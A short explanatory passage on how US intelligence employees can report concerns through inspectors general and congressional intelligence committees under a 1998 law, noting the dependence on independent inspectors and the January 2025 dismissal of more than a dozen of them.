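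People inside classified programmes also need somewhere to report problems, since giving secrets to a journalist may be a crime. A 1998 US law lets intelligence employees take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. This keeps the secret within a small group, but it relies on inspectors who can displease the government without losing their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.
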